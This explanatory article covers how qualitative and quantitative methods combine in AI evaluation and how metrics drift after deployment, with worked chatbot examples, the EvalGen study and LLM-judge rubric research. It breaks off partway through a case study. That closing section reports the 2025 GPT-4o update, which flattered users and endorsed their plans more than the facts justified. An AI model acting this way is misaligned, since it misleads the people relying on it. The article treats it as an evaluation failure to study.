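# Combining qualitative and quantitative methods in AI evaluation, and how metrics drift after deployment

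## What the two kinds of evidence measure, and why scores change

AI evaluation means finding out what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how it affects its users. Evaluators use two kinds of evidence. Quantitative evaluation judges a system by counts, rates or scores produced under a fixed rule. Examples include the share of test questions it answers correctly and the result of an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares measured outcomes. Qualitative evaluation judges a system by interpreting outputs, transcripts, interviews or observed use, without first reducing them to scores. A mixed-methods design sets out the order in which to gather the two kinds of evidence and how to combine them.

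Metric drift is a change over time in what a score means or in how well it tracks what matters. It can happen even when nobody has changed the system.

An imaginary shop counts a conversation with its support chatbot as resolved if the customer neither asks for a human nor writes again within three days. In one month, 9,200 of 10,000 conversations meet this rule, so the chatbot's resolution rate is 92%. Someone who reads a few dozen transcripts of "resolved" conversations will find a customer who got exactly what she needed, one who gave up, and one who left content after the chatbot misstated the refund policy. The rule counts all three as successes. The 800 conversations it counts as failures include one in which the customer wrote again the next day to say thank you.

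If the reader of transcripts draws 30 at random and finds no false statement about refunds, the true share of conversations containing one could still be nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level, or more than 900 customers a month. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a template for documenting evaluations of systems that people use interactively, similarly says that numbers allow generalisation and comparison between groups, while interpretation gives a deeper account of behaviour and is not always meant to generalise. In one of its examples, twelve professional journalists tried AngleKindling, a tool that suggests story angles, and an existing tool, then filled in ratings and gave interviews. AngleKindling scored higher, and the interviews provided reasons for its failures and ideas for fixing them.

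### From an idea to a number in four steps

A score like 92% results from a chain of decisions. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, described that chain for political scientists, seeking one standard for both quantitative and qualitative research. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted it to generative AI, arguing that its capabilities and harms are as abstract and disputed as ideology or democracy. Both versions have four levels: a broad concept, a precise definition, an instrument and a score.

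The broad concept is everything people might mean by a word. For the chatbot, the word is "help", which a customer, a finance director and a consumer lawyer would each understand differently. Evaluators can only study these meanings through interpretation, and customer interviews and old complaints are good places to start.

The precise definition includes only some of those meanings and ties them to things an observer could see. The shop's definition might require that the customer's original problem is gone and that everything the chatbot said about company policy was true. Deciding what to leave out, such as courtesy, requires a judgment about what the measurement is for. Wallach and colleagues work through a harder case, text that demeans social groups. They begin with a published definition that is too loose to count with, then draw on social psychology and sociolinguistics for recognisable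 patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and count how many of these patterns an output contains. People from the groups concerned can then dispute the list, for example by pointing out that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

The instrument is whatever produces the numbers, such as a classifier, a set of guidelines for human graders, a scoring rule, or a formula for adding up scores. The shop's instrument is its three-day rule. The shop could instead have hired graders or used an LLM judge, a language model that scores an AI system's outputs. Using human graders involves interpretation in choosing the graders, in selecting examples and counterexamples for their guidelines, and in running pilot rounds, where the graders discover that they read the guidelines differently.

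The score comes from applying the instrument to particular data, so its meaning depends on which conversations the shop sampled and which customers the shop wants to draw conclusions about. Interpreting the score means reading the odd cases and deciding what claim the score can support.

Separating the steps shows that the 92% is flawed because the definition mentions true statements about policy, but the three-day rule doesn't check for them. Wallach and colleagues think much of machine learning has this sort of problem because it goes straight from the broad concept to the instrument. Crowdworkers for two widely used stereotyping benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, had only a high-level definition to work from. They had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and they may have reached contradictory answers. Benchmarks for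 mathematical reasoning differ even in the broad concept they start from, since MATH was designed with problem-solving ability in mind and FrontierMath with potential contributions to research.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. An abstract concept has no answer key, so evaluators gather several kinds of evidence. Wallach and colleagues list seven, which they call lenses. The right-hand column applies each lens to the imaginary chatbot.

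| Lens | What the evaluator examines | A check on the 92% |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether the definition and the instrument look reasonable | A support agent objects that customers who give up count as successes |
| Content validity | Whether the definition covers the important parts of the concept, and the instrument fits the definition | The rule has no test for false policy statements |
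| Convergent validity | Whether scores resemble those from other, validated measures of the same or a similar concept | Trained graders score 200 of the same conversations |
| Discriminant validity | Whether scores differ from measures of different concepts | The rate should not simply follow the length of the conversation |
| Hypothesis validity | Whether scores bear out what people already know about the concept | Password resets should come out easier than billing disputes |
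| Predictive validity | Whether scores predict related events outside the measure | Customers with unresolved problems should cancel more often |
| Consequential validity | What follows from measuring at all | Managers rewarded for the rate may hide the button for a human agent |

Recording data carefully does not make up for a weak link between what is recorded and what the evaluation is meant to measure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars as an example. California required companies testing such cars to report each time the automated system stopped driving, called a disengagement. A company can log every disengagement correctly and still have no measure of how safe its cars are compared with a rival's, because the two companies chose different routes, vehicles and testing strategies.

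Adcock and Collier also wanted researchers to keep disputes about measurement separate from disputes about concepts. The argument over COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant in a US criminal case will reoffend, shows why. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts how journalists at ProPublica found that the tool's false positive rates were higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups, meaning roughly that defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. More data would not have settled the argument, because the two sides defined fairness differently and each could support its claim from the same records.

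Validity also depends on the use, so an instrument that is valid in one context may not be valid in another. Wallach and colleagues hold that evaluators must examine validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context. A deployed system's context changes without anybody deciding to change it.

### Interpret first, count first, or do both at once

Three basic designs recur in the mixed-methods literature, and *Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research* sorts them by purpose.

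In an exploratory sequential design, researchers interpret a small sample first and then count what they found in a larger one. The shop's staff might read 60 transcripts, notice that the chatbot often ends awkward conversations by offering a voucher, define that behaviour and count it across all 10,000. *How to … do mixed‐methods research* describes an example from outside AI, in which Fisher and colleagues studied the prescribing activities of hospital pharmacists. They interviewed 27 people individually or in groups, sorted the responses into themes, and used the themes to write a survey that 274 people answered. This design guards against counting the wrong thing, but the first sample is small, so a problem that appears in none of the 60 transcripts will not be counted.

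In an explanatory sequential design, evaluators collect the numbers first and then use qualitative analysis to explain them. If the resolution rate falls in March, staff read a sample of that month's failures. Shahhosseini and Hamzehgardeshi followed this order when they gave 361 nurses questionnaires about continuing education and then interviewed 25. This order saves time because staff can use the numbers to decide what to read. However, they miss errors that inflate the metric, because nobody reads the transcript of a customer who gave up if the rule counted it as a success.

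In a convergent design, evaluators collect qualitative and quantitative evidence over the same period and compare the results. This takes more resources, and the team must decide what to do when the results disagree.

The names are imprecise. *A mixed methods contribution to the study of health public policies* raises the objection that either kind of data can explain or explore, depending on the case. Schoonenboom and Johnson (2017), in *How to Construct a Mixed Methods Research Design*, add that the timing of the two strands is separate from whether one depends on the other. A team can run a survey and interviews in the same week and still use the survey results to decide what to look for when analyzing the interviews. In their view, the point of integration, where the two strands meet, may be the most important decision in the design.

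Why combine the methods at all? Greene, Caracelli and Graham (1989), in *Toward a Conceptual Framework for Mixed-Method Evaluation Designs*, drew up a list of five purposes from the theoretical literature and refined it on 57 published evaluations. Researchers still use it:

- Triangulation looks for agreement between results from different methods. Graders and the three-day rule both put the rate near 90%.
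- Complementarity uses one method to clarify or elaborate the results of the other. Transcripts show what an "unresolved" billing dispute looks like.
- Development uses the results of one method to build the other. Themes from interviews become categories in the grading guidelines.
- Initiation goes looking for contradiction and fresh questions. Staff interview customers whose conversations passed the rule and who then closed their accounts.
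- Expansion widens the inquiry by giving different methods different parts of it. Logs cover speed, and interviews cover trust.

The same review found that evaluators often claimed triangulation without a design that allowed it, and that relatively few combined the two kinds of data in their analysis (Greene and colleagues). Decades later, studies often still don't say why they mix methods. *Beyond integration* (Krumsvik and Johansen, 2026) cites a review of 57 studies in educational psychology in which 35.1% gave no identifiable reason for doing so.

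Krumsvik and Johansen also argue against treating agreement between qualitative and quantitative results as the goal. They describe a psychological treatment after which average symptom scores improve, but in interviews some patients report feeling no better, having bad experiences, or gaining in ways the questionnaire does not cover. Both sets of findings can be right, because the average describes the group rather than each patient, and the questionnaire may leave out part of what "better" means. A researcher who discards one set to get a tidy result loses the most useful finding in the study. The same applies to a chatbot whose resolution rate rises while its customers grow more irritated.

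### Three sources of a change in score

Suppose the chatbot's rate falls from 92% to 85% over a year. The simplest explanation is that the system changed. The supplier may have replaced the underlying model, an engineer may have edited the instructions the chatbot receives with every message, or somebody may have deleted a help article it relied on.

The conditions may instead have changed, in either of two ways. Data shift is a change in the inputs or cases that a deployed system meets. In December, for example, far more people write about late parcels. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and the correct outputs. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, customers ask the same question and the chatbot gives the same reply, but the reply is now wrong. If x is the input and y is the correct output, their joint distribution is P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x). Data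 shift in the narrow sense changes P(x), and concept drift changes P(y | x).

A third possibility is that the instrument changed. New graders may be harsher than the old ones. This is a rater effect, the part of a score that depends on who or what did the scoring. An LLM judge's supplier may update it. Graders' standards can shift as they see more outputs (criteria drift). On a public benchmark, the questions may end up in a model's training data (contamination), or the best systems may all score so high that the test no longer separates them (saturation). Official statistics have the same weakness. Lin and colleagues note that California has since adopted new reporting rules for autonomous vehicles, so anyone comparing years has to allow for a change in what companies report.

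Raw counts can also mislead through what Lin and colleagues call exposure mismatch. A system that serves twice as many people will produce more complaints even if it is no worse. For the same reason, a study of Waymo's driverless cars that reported crashes relative to 7.14 million miles driven supports a stronger comparison than a list of crashes does, though the roads and conditions still have to match those of the human drivers in the comparison.

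A team can often tell the three sources apart by holding two of them constant. First, it gives last year's transcripts, with the dates removed, to this year's graders. If the old conversations now score 86%, most of the fall comes from the grading. Next, it puts last year's customer questions to this year's chatbot and has the same graders score both the old and new answers, which isolates the effect of changes to the system. Any remaining change suggests that the conditions have changed. The replay is imperfect because recorded customers can't respond to the new answers. Both tests also require saved transcripts, so a shop that kept only its scores can't run them.

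Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976) studied questionnaires that employees filled in before and after programmes meant to improve their workplaces, and distinguished three kinds of change, all of which can affect customer ratings of the chatbot. Alpha change is a real change in the thing measured, on a scale that has stayed the same, as when the chatbot answers better and ratings rise. Beta change occurs when respondents recalibrate the scale. For example, customers who have met better chatbots elsewhere may give three stars to service that used to earn four. Gamma change occurs when respondents redefine the concept. For example, "helpful" may once have meant that the chatbot explained how to get a refund, and now mean that it issues the refund itself. Statistics can give hints of beta and gamma change, but the direct way to find out is to ask people what they meant by their ratings.

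### An unchanged model with a falling metric

A metric can fall steeply even when the model, the instrument and the definition stay the same. Suppose the shop adds a small classifier that raises an alarm when a customer seems to be reporting fraud, so that a human can step in. Its sensitivity is 0.80, meaning it catches 80% of real fraud reports, and its specificity is 0.90, meaning it raises no alarm on 90% of other conversations. During a wave of card fraud, 10% of conversations are fraud reports. After the wave passes, this share, called the prevalence, drops to 2%.

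| Per 1,000 conversations | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Real fraud reports | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| Other conversations | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |
| Share of all conversations classified correctly | 89.0% | 89.8% |

With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence p, the share of alarms that are correct is

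Se · p / (Se · p + (1 − Sp) · (1 − p)).

The model hasn't changed, but staff who handle its alarms will feel that it has gotten worse, because six in seven alarms are now false. Someone watching overall accuracy will report a slight improvement. To get precision back to 47% at the lower prevalence, with the same sensitivity, the shop would need a specificity of about 98.2%, which means cutting false alarms by more than four fifths.

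The cause is a shift in the cases the system receives, although this is hard to separate cleanly from concept drift here. An ambiguous message ("there's a payment I don't recognise") is less likely to be real fraud when fraud is rare, so P(y | x) has also changed a little. The arithmetic also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay constant, but they may not, because the fraud reports that remain after a wave can be of a different kind. To check, the shop needs people to label a random sample of conversations that raised no alarm as well as those that did, because the alarms alone can't show how many cases the classifier missed.

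### When graders agree

Labels of that sort come from people or LLM judges, and they differ among themselves. Raw agreement is a poor guide to how much. If two graders each mark nearly everything "resolved", they will agree most of the time even if neither has read a word. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

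Suppose two graders read 100 transcripts. Both mark the same 88 as resolved and the same 4 as unresolved. They disagree on the other 8, and each grader marks four of those as resolved. Raw agreement is 92%, but that is much less reassuring after correcting for chance. Each grader used "resolved" 92 times, so chance agreement is 0.92² + 0.08² = 0.853, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46.

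Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If each grader had marked half the transcripts as resolved, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 92% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. So a team that sees kappa fall between two quarters should check how common each label was before blaming the graders. A high kappa is evidence only that graders are consistent, since two graders who misunderstand the refund policy in the same way will still agree.

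### Monitoring without labels, and the way back to testing

After launch, labels are often scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources on how organisations monitor their deployed systems, 37 of them academic and 57 from practitioners and vendors. Fifteen of the sources report trouble with missing ground truth. Correct outcomes arrive late or never, and sometimes fixing a problem makes the outcome impossible to observe. For example, once a human agent takes over a conversation, nobody can learn whether the chatbot would have solved the problem.

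Without labels, a team can still check incoming data for gaps and errors. It can also compare the distributions of the system's inputs and outputs with those from a reference period. A change in the inputs is called feature drift, which is one form of data shift, and a change in the outputs is called prediction drift. The team can track which inputs most influence the predictions, along with response times, failures and costs. For generative systems, teams also log each request and response and the steps an agent takes, and have an LLM judge score them. They can look for further hints in users' behaviour and feedback.

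These are all proxies. If the chatbot suddenly sends twice as many customers to the returns page, its outputs have drifted, but it may be right to do so because a faulty product has gone on sale. Naveed and colleagues state that prediction drift alone does not establish worse performance. The larger problem is that proxies can miss wrong answers. After the shop shortens its return period, inputs and outputs can look the same as before even though the answers are now wrong. Only two of the 94 sources in the review monitor this kind of change, called concept drift, the lowest figure for any property. Naveed and colleagues list as an open problem how far teams can trust a proxy in place of real outcomes.

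Evidence that monitoring works is thin as well. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live production. Detection and alerting are mostly automated, but people still largely choose what to measure and work out why an alarm went off. Finding the root cause is the most frequently reported difficulty. Investigating an alert is therefore usually an explanatory sequential study, even if nobody planned it as one.

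Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, want findings from monitoring to inform the tests that developers run before launch. In their example, a model that writes computer code passes its tests because the code runs, but monitoring after release might show that users often misunderstand and misapply the code. The developers would then add a test of legibility, so the next model would be judged by a better definition of good code. Medicine already uses this kind of feedback. Reports to a US database of vaccine side effects helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Failures along racial lines in a US database of medical-device incidents informed new guidance on who should take part in trials before approval.

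AI evaluation had little of this to build on when Weidinger and colleagues wrote. They cite Rauh and colleagues (2024), who found that by December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI had considered human–AI interaction and fewer than 10% had considered the wider context. Weidinger and colleagues saw some promise in two efforts to build tests from real use: Clio, from the AI company Anthropic, and WildBench, from the research institute AllenAI.

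## Writing evaluation criteria by grading outputs: the EvalGen study

The imaginary shop defined "resolved" before anybody had read many of its chatbot's conversations. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built EvalGen, a tool for people in that position, who have to decide what counts as a good output and turn the decision into automatic checks. They first measured how well the tool's checks matched human grades. Then they watched nine practitioners use it and noticed that the practitioners' grading changed, because they revised their idea of "good" as they read the outputs.

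Developers who build products on language models usually run a prompt on hundreds or thousands of inputs and can't read all the outputs, so they write checks that pass or fail each one. Some checks are ordinary code, which can count words or look for a link. Others are LLM judges, which can assess qualities that are hard to express in code, such as concision. But LLM judges make the same sorts of mistakes as the models they score, and a small change in their instructions can change their verdicts. Somebody has to compare those verdicts with human judgment, while grading few enough outputs that the checks still save work.

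### How EvalGen chooses its checks

EvalGen uses the minutes that a developer would otherwise spend waiting for a model to finish.

1. GPT-4 suggests criteria in plain language, based on the developer's prompt. The developer edits, deletes or adds criteria and decides whether code or an LLM judge should check each one.
2. GPT-4 writes candidate checks for each criterion, usually several. EvalGen runs them on all the outputs and drops those that crash.
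3. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs one at a time with a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the grades. The developer can limit how often a check may fail good outputs.
5. A report card shows how well the chosen checks match the grades, and a table lists their verdicts on every output, including those that nobody graded.

Users grade each output with a single thumbs up or thumbs down, which is quick but loses information. A thumbs up counts as passing every criterion, and a thumbs down doesn't show which criterion the output failed. EvalGen picks the outputs to grade, alternating between those that look bad and those that look fine according to the candidate checks. Picking outputs at random instead gave sets of checks whose quality varied widely across ten trials with 16 grades each.

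Shankar and colleagues measure the match between checks and grades with two rates and a summary figure:

Coverage = bad outputs that at least one check fails / all bad outputs

False failure rate (FFR) = good outputs that at least one check fails / all good outputs

Alignment = 2 × Coverage × (1 − FFR) / (Coverage + (1 − FFR))

Alignment is the harmonic mean of coverage and 1 − FFR, which lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would. A check that fails everything has perfect coverage and an alignment of zero. (The paper's main text loosely describes alignment as the harmonic mean of coverage and FFR, but its results fit the formula above.)

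One test compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that generates its own criteria without asking the user. The test used 100 product descriptions that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written from Amazon listings and customer reviews. Two of the researchers graded all of them and judged 49 bad, often because a description repeated criticism from a review or ran too long. The description counts below are calculated from the published rates.

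| | EvalGen | SPADE |
|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 4 | 9 |
| Bad descriptions caught, out of 49 | 36 | 24 |
| Good descriptions wrongly failed, out of 51 | 20 | 20 |
| Coverage | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| FFR | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Alignment | 66% | 54% |

For EvalGen, the harmonic mean of 0.73 and 0.61 is 0.66. Some of SPADE's checks were unrealistic, such as code that searched for phrases like "never order" and "disappointed". EvalGen used an LLM judge to decide whether a description was positive throughout.

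An alignment of 66% is modest, since tossing a coin for each description would give about 50%. EvalGen's checks failed 56 descriptions, 20 of which were good, and passed 13 bad ones. On a second task, summarising 84 conversations between doctors and patients, both tools reached 48%, though EvalGen needed three checks and SPADE five. The same research team chose EvalGen's criteria and produced the answer key. SPADE had the advantage of working from all the graded outputs, while EvalGen had only 16 per task.

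### Nine practitioners with changing standards

Shankar and colleagues recruited the nine practitioners through Twitter. All had experience building on language models, and each had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of checks while thinking aloud. The task was to check how GPT-3.5-Turbo handled 100 tweets. The model had to pick out up to three well-known entities in each tweet and describe each entity in one sentence, without extracting hashtags. One participant switched to a different task.

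The researchers analysed the sessions using open and axial coding, a common way of drawing findings from transcripts without fixing the categories beforehand. In open coding, an analyst attaches short labels to passages of interest. A hesitant "I guess" during grading might get the label "unsure of grade". In axial coding, the analyst groups related labels into broader categories. "Unsure of grade" and "went back to change a grade" might both belong under "standards still forming". Shankar and colleagues labelled individual sentences, grouped the labels into themes for each participant, and then merged the themes across all nine participants.

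The EvalGen study found that participants needed criteria to grade outputs but worked out those criteria by grading. The study calls the resulting change "criteria drift," and it took two forms. Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output in which an entity was not a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes dropped the hash sign from #Nike and listed Nike as an entity. This participant had to decide whether a rule against hashtags also prohibited that, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

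Participants who thought they agreed on the hashtag rule also interpreted it differently. Two of them received the same code, which looked for the hash character. That worked for the participant who wanted Nike listed without the sign, but not for the one who wanted Nike left out altogether. More grading would not have helped the second participant, because all the candidate checks were based on the same misreading of the rule. When the researchers asked all nine participants how far they agreed that the checks matched their grades, answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

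This finding undermines the alignment figure, which treats the grades as fixed. Suppose the people who graded the product descriptions later decide that ten of the 13 bad ones that got through are acceptable. Coverage becomes 36 of 39, FFR becomes 20 of 61, and alignment rises from 66% to 78%, although the checks have not changed. In this study the quantitative results came first, and they could not have revealed the problem because the calculation does not account for graders changing their minds. When that happens, the team has to grade again and recalculate.

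A study of nine people can show that criteria drift happens and what it looks like, but not how common it is. Shankar and colleagues saw each form in five of the nine. Even if the nine had been a random sample of practitioners, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 21% to 86%, and they had in fact answered a call for people interested in validating LLM judges. The sessions were also short, so the participants' standards might have settled after another hour. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria changed in response to what the model did, and a new model or prompt would give people new behaviour to respond to. They compare this to a court, where standards are never fully settled because new cases keep arriving. Their argument is reasonable, but the study didn't follow anyone long enough to test it and didn't cover deployed systems.

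The models are also old now, and newer ones write better code and make fewer crude errors, so the coverage and FFR figures are a poor guide to what such a tool could achieve today. The observation about people has held up better. In *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), 15 practitioners at one company wrote criteria for LLM judges and ran 131 recorded evaluations. When participants scored outputs singly rather than in pairs, the most common revision was to make a definition more specific (37%). Another 18% of revisions switched to a different judge model, and some participants changed their own verdicts. Switching judges or changing verdicts can produce agreement without improving the criteria.

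In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) later watched 12 practitioners use a language model to score material such as essays, CVs and patient records. These participants also worked out their criteria gradually, and one wondered whether the list would ever be exhaustive. The study is not a fully independent replication, because three of the EvalGen researchers also worked on it.

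### Learning from outputs or overfitting to them

Someone who revises a criterion after reading outputs may have come to understand better what she wants, or she may have got used to what the model produces and lowered or changed her standards to match. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns could have happened for either reason.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raised this question in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, after comparing criteria written before and after the writers saw any outputs. The study included five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay people who had used dietary advice or tutoring, and five language models. Each person worked through three scenarios, typically spending ten minutes on criteria from the prompt alone and another fifteen after reading three outputs.

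Some of the later criteria seem to reflect learning, such as one dietitian's rule against paleo diets and carb cycling, added after an output recommended them. Others look more like imitation, because experts, lay people and models all added criteria for things the outputs already contained, such as bulleted lists or an encouraging tone. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before reading the outputs, and an average of 4.2 each afterwards. The language models' criteria stayed closest to the outputs and, unlike the people's, did not address what was missing or wrong. In one scenario, a model's criteria called for an explanation of the glycaemic index, but a dietitian wanted the term left out.

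Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new data, but they leave the question open. Their design can't settle it, because the instructions asked everyone to refine or add criteria in the second phase, and no group spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without outputs to read. A better test would apply both sets of criteria to fresh outputs from another model and see which set agreed more closely with the verdicts of independent experts. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether either set leads to more reliable scores.

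They advise experts to write criteria before seeing any outputs and, if there is money for it, to return later to look for errors and omissions. One EvalGen participant wanted the opposite, a tool that forces everybody to read at least 20 examples first. A team can get much of the benefit of both by keeping the experts' first list and recording which output prompted each later addition. A colleague can then ask whether the addition would make sense for a different model.

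### Rating the same idea twice

Scores can also change while the criteria stay the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, with a median gap of 23 days. Six of the ideas were generated by an AI system, and the seventh was the same human-written idea both times, repeated without warning. Participants scored each idea from 0 to 10 for overall quality and rated it on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

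People often gave the repeated idea a different score the second time. The intraclass correlation was 0.586 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.76), where 1 means that people repeated their ratings exactly and a value near 0 means that the first rating barely predicts the second. One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points out of ten before we could be confident that their opinion had changed. The average score rose by 0.44 points, but the confidence interval for that rise, −0.12 to 1.01, includes zero. Despite the paper's title, the evidence for inconsistent ratings is much stronger than the evidence for drift in one direction.

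The weight participants gave to each of the eight qualities did not change detectably. This is not evidence against criteria drift, because the researchers supplied the list and participants could not add to it or rewrite it. It means that a team's scores can be unstable even when its written criteria are fixed, for reasons other than differences in severity between raters.

Zhang and colleagues then showed how this can mislead developers. They tuned an automatic evaluator to the first-round ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the unchanged human idea gained 0.44. After subtracting each person's own shift on the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. That interval is wide enough to include a modest real gain, and nearly half of the AI ideas were the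 same in both rounds. Without the repeated idea, the team would have had no reason to question the 0.29-point gain, and they recommend including such repeats in every round.

### Giving an LLM judge a revised rubric

When people revise a criterion, they expect an LLM judge to apply the new version. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 medical conversations by reversing the meaning of the criterion while keeping the answers the same, so every verdict should have flipped. The judge's verdict flipped for only 16.8% of the answers written by the open model Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain so many failures.

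More ordinary edits do have effects, though these depend on the judge. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave edited rubrics to two older models and compared their scores with those of human graders who had used the original rubrics. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters order items identically and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. Adding examples and context mostly helped. For word choice in one set of essays, however, the additions raised GPT-4o's tau from 0.45 to 0.55 and lowered Llama's from 0.55 to 0.51. A team that changes its rubric and its judge model in the same month will therefore struggle to tell which change moved the score.

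Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, asked whether disagreement among judges can guide revisions to a rubric, using newer judges that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They found the clauses on which five judges disagreed most, had a model rewrite only those, and rescored everything. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but allows any number of raters. Rewriting an equal number of other clauses did not have this effect. However, the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change, and on two further datasets neither kind of agreement improved by the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

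Han and Kim's explanation is that an unclear clause has several possible readings, and the model rewriting it picks one with no way of knowing which one the human graders had in mind. They suggest using the judges' disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a small set of human labels or the graders' original instructions to settle what those clauses mean.

### Freezing criteria, revising them and re-scoring

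One EvalGen participant asked how to maintain checks over time: "do I have to rerun this entire process?" Suppose the shop's graders notice in June that the chatbot ends some awkward conversations by offering a voucher instead of an answer, and they revise the rubric so that these conversations fail. The table gives invented success rates under both versions of the rubric.

| Rubric | January conversations | June conversations |
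|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 90% |
| Revised | 76% | 81% |

If the shop keeps the original rubric, it can compare January's 88% with June's 90%, but both figures count some conversations as successes that it now regards as failures. If it switches to the revised rubric without rescoring January, it will compare January's 88% with June's 81% and see a decline that did not happen. Rescoring the January conversations with the revised rubric gives 76%, which shows an improvement of five points. The gap between the two rubrics' scores also shrank from 12 points to nine, so the voucher habit became less common.

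Shankar and colleagues point out that instructors do something similar, often updating a marking rubric as they come across common errors. A careful instructor then goes back to the scripts already marked, which takes an evening with 30 scripts but would take far longer with the shop's 10,000 conversations a month.

Machine scoring is now cheap. Han and Kim paid $236.69 for 129,770 judge requests, or less than a fifth of a cent each, though long transcripts would cost more. But the scores are noisy. When GPT-6 Luna scored the same summaries under the same rubric, two runs gave different scores about a quarter of the time. A participant in the study by Chopra and colleagues complained that an identical prompt produced a different distribution of scores. So the shop should rerun the original rubric as well, to see how much scores vary when nothing has changed.

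When re-scoring is slow, criteria can also become fixed without anyone deciding to fix them. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of a team developing a chatbot, describes experts who could not immediately see how changing a criterion affected the LLM judge's scores. They limited themselves to minor edits.

For a short experiment, such as an A/B test of two prompts, it makes sense to freeze the criteria until the test ends and note ideas for the next version. A measure that runs for years will need revision, and each published score should then be labeled with the rubric version used. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of documentation templates for LLM judges, similarly calls for users to record how they define each criterion, how they validated new ones, and whether criteria from another setting still apply.

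Human grading takes the most time, because a new criterion needs fresh human labels before anybody can trust a judge to apply it. If the shop relied only on people, grading 400 random conversations from each month at three minutes each would take 40 hours. The margin of error on the difference between the months would be nearly six points, too wide to confirm a five-point improvement. Reducing it to three points would take about 1,400 conversations from each month, or 140 hours of grading, and the graders might well want to revise the rubric again before they finished.

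## The 2025 GPT-4o update that metrics approved and testers doubted

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or endorse their plans more than the facts justify. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing it three days after the rollout ended. Its test scores and user ratings had been good. Some staff who tried it by hand had doubts. Like the EvalGen participants, they were reacting to something in the outputs that no existing check measured.

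OpenAI published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added details in a New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### Four kinds of review before launch

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then compared these in A/B tests, and a version that staff called HH won. The table combines the two accounts of what each kind of review covered and showed.

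| Review | What OpenAI examined | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts, covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Hands-on testing ("vibe checks") | How the model felt to experienced staff who spent a long time talking to it | Some testers found it slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harms by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
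| Small A/B tests | Thumbs up and thumbs down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |

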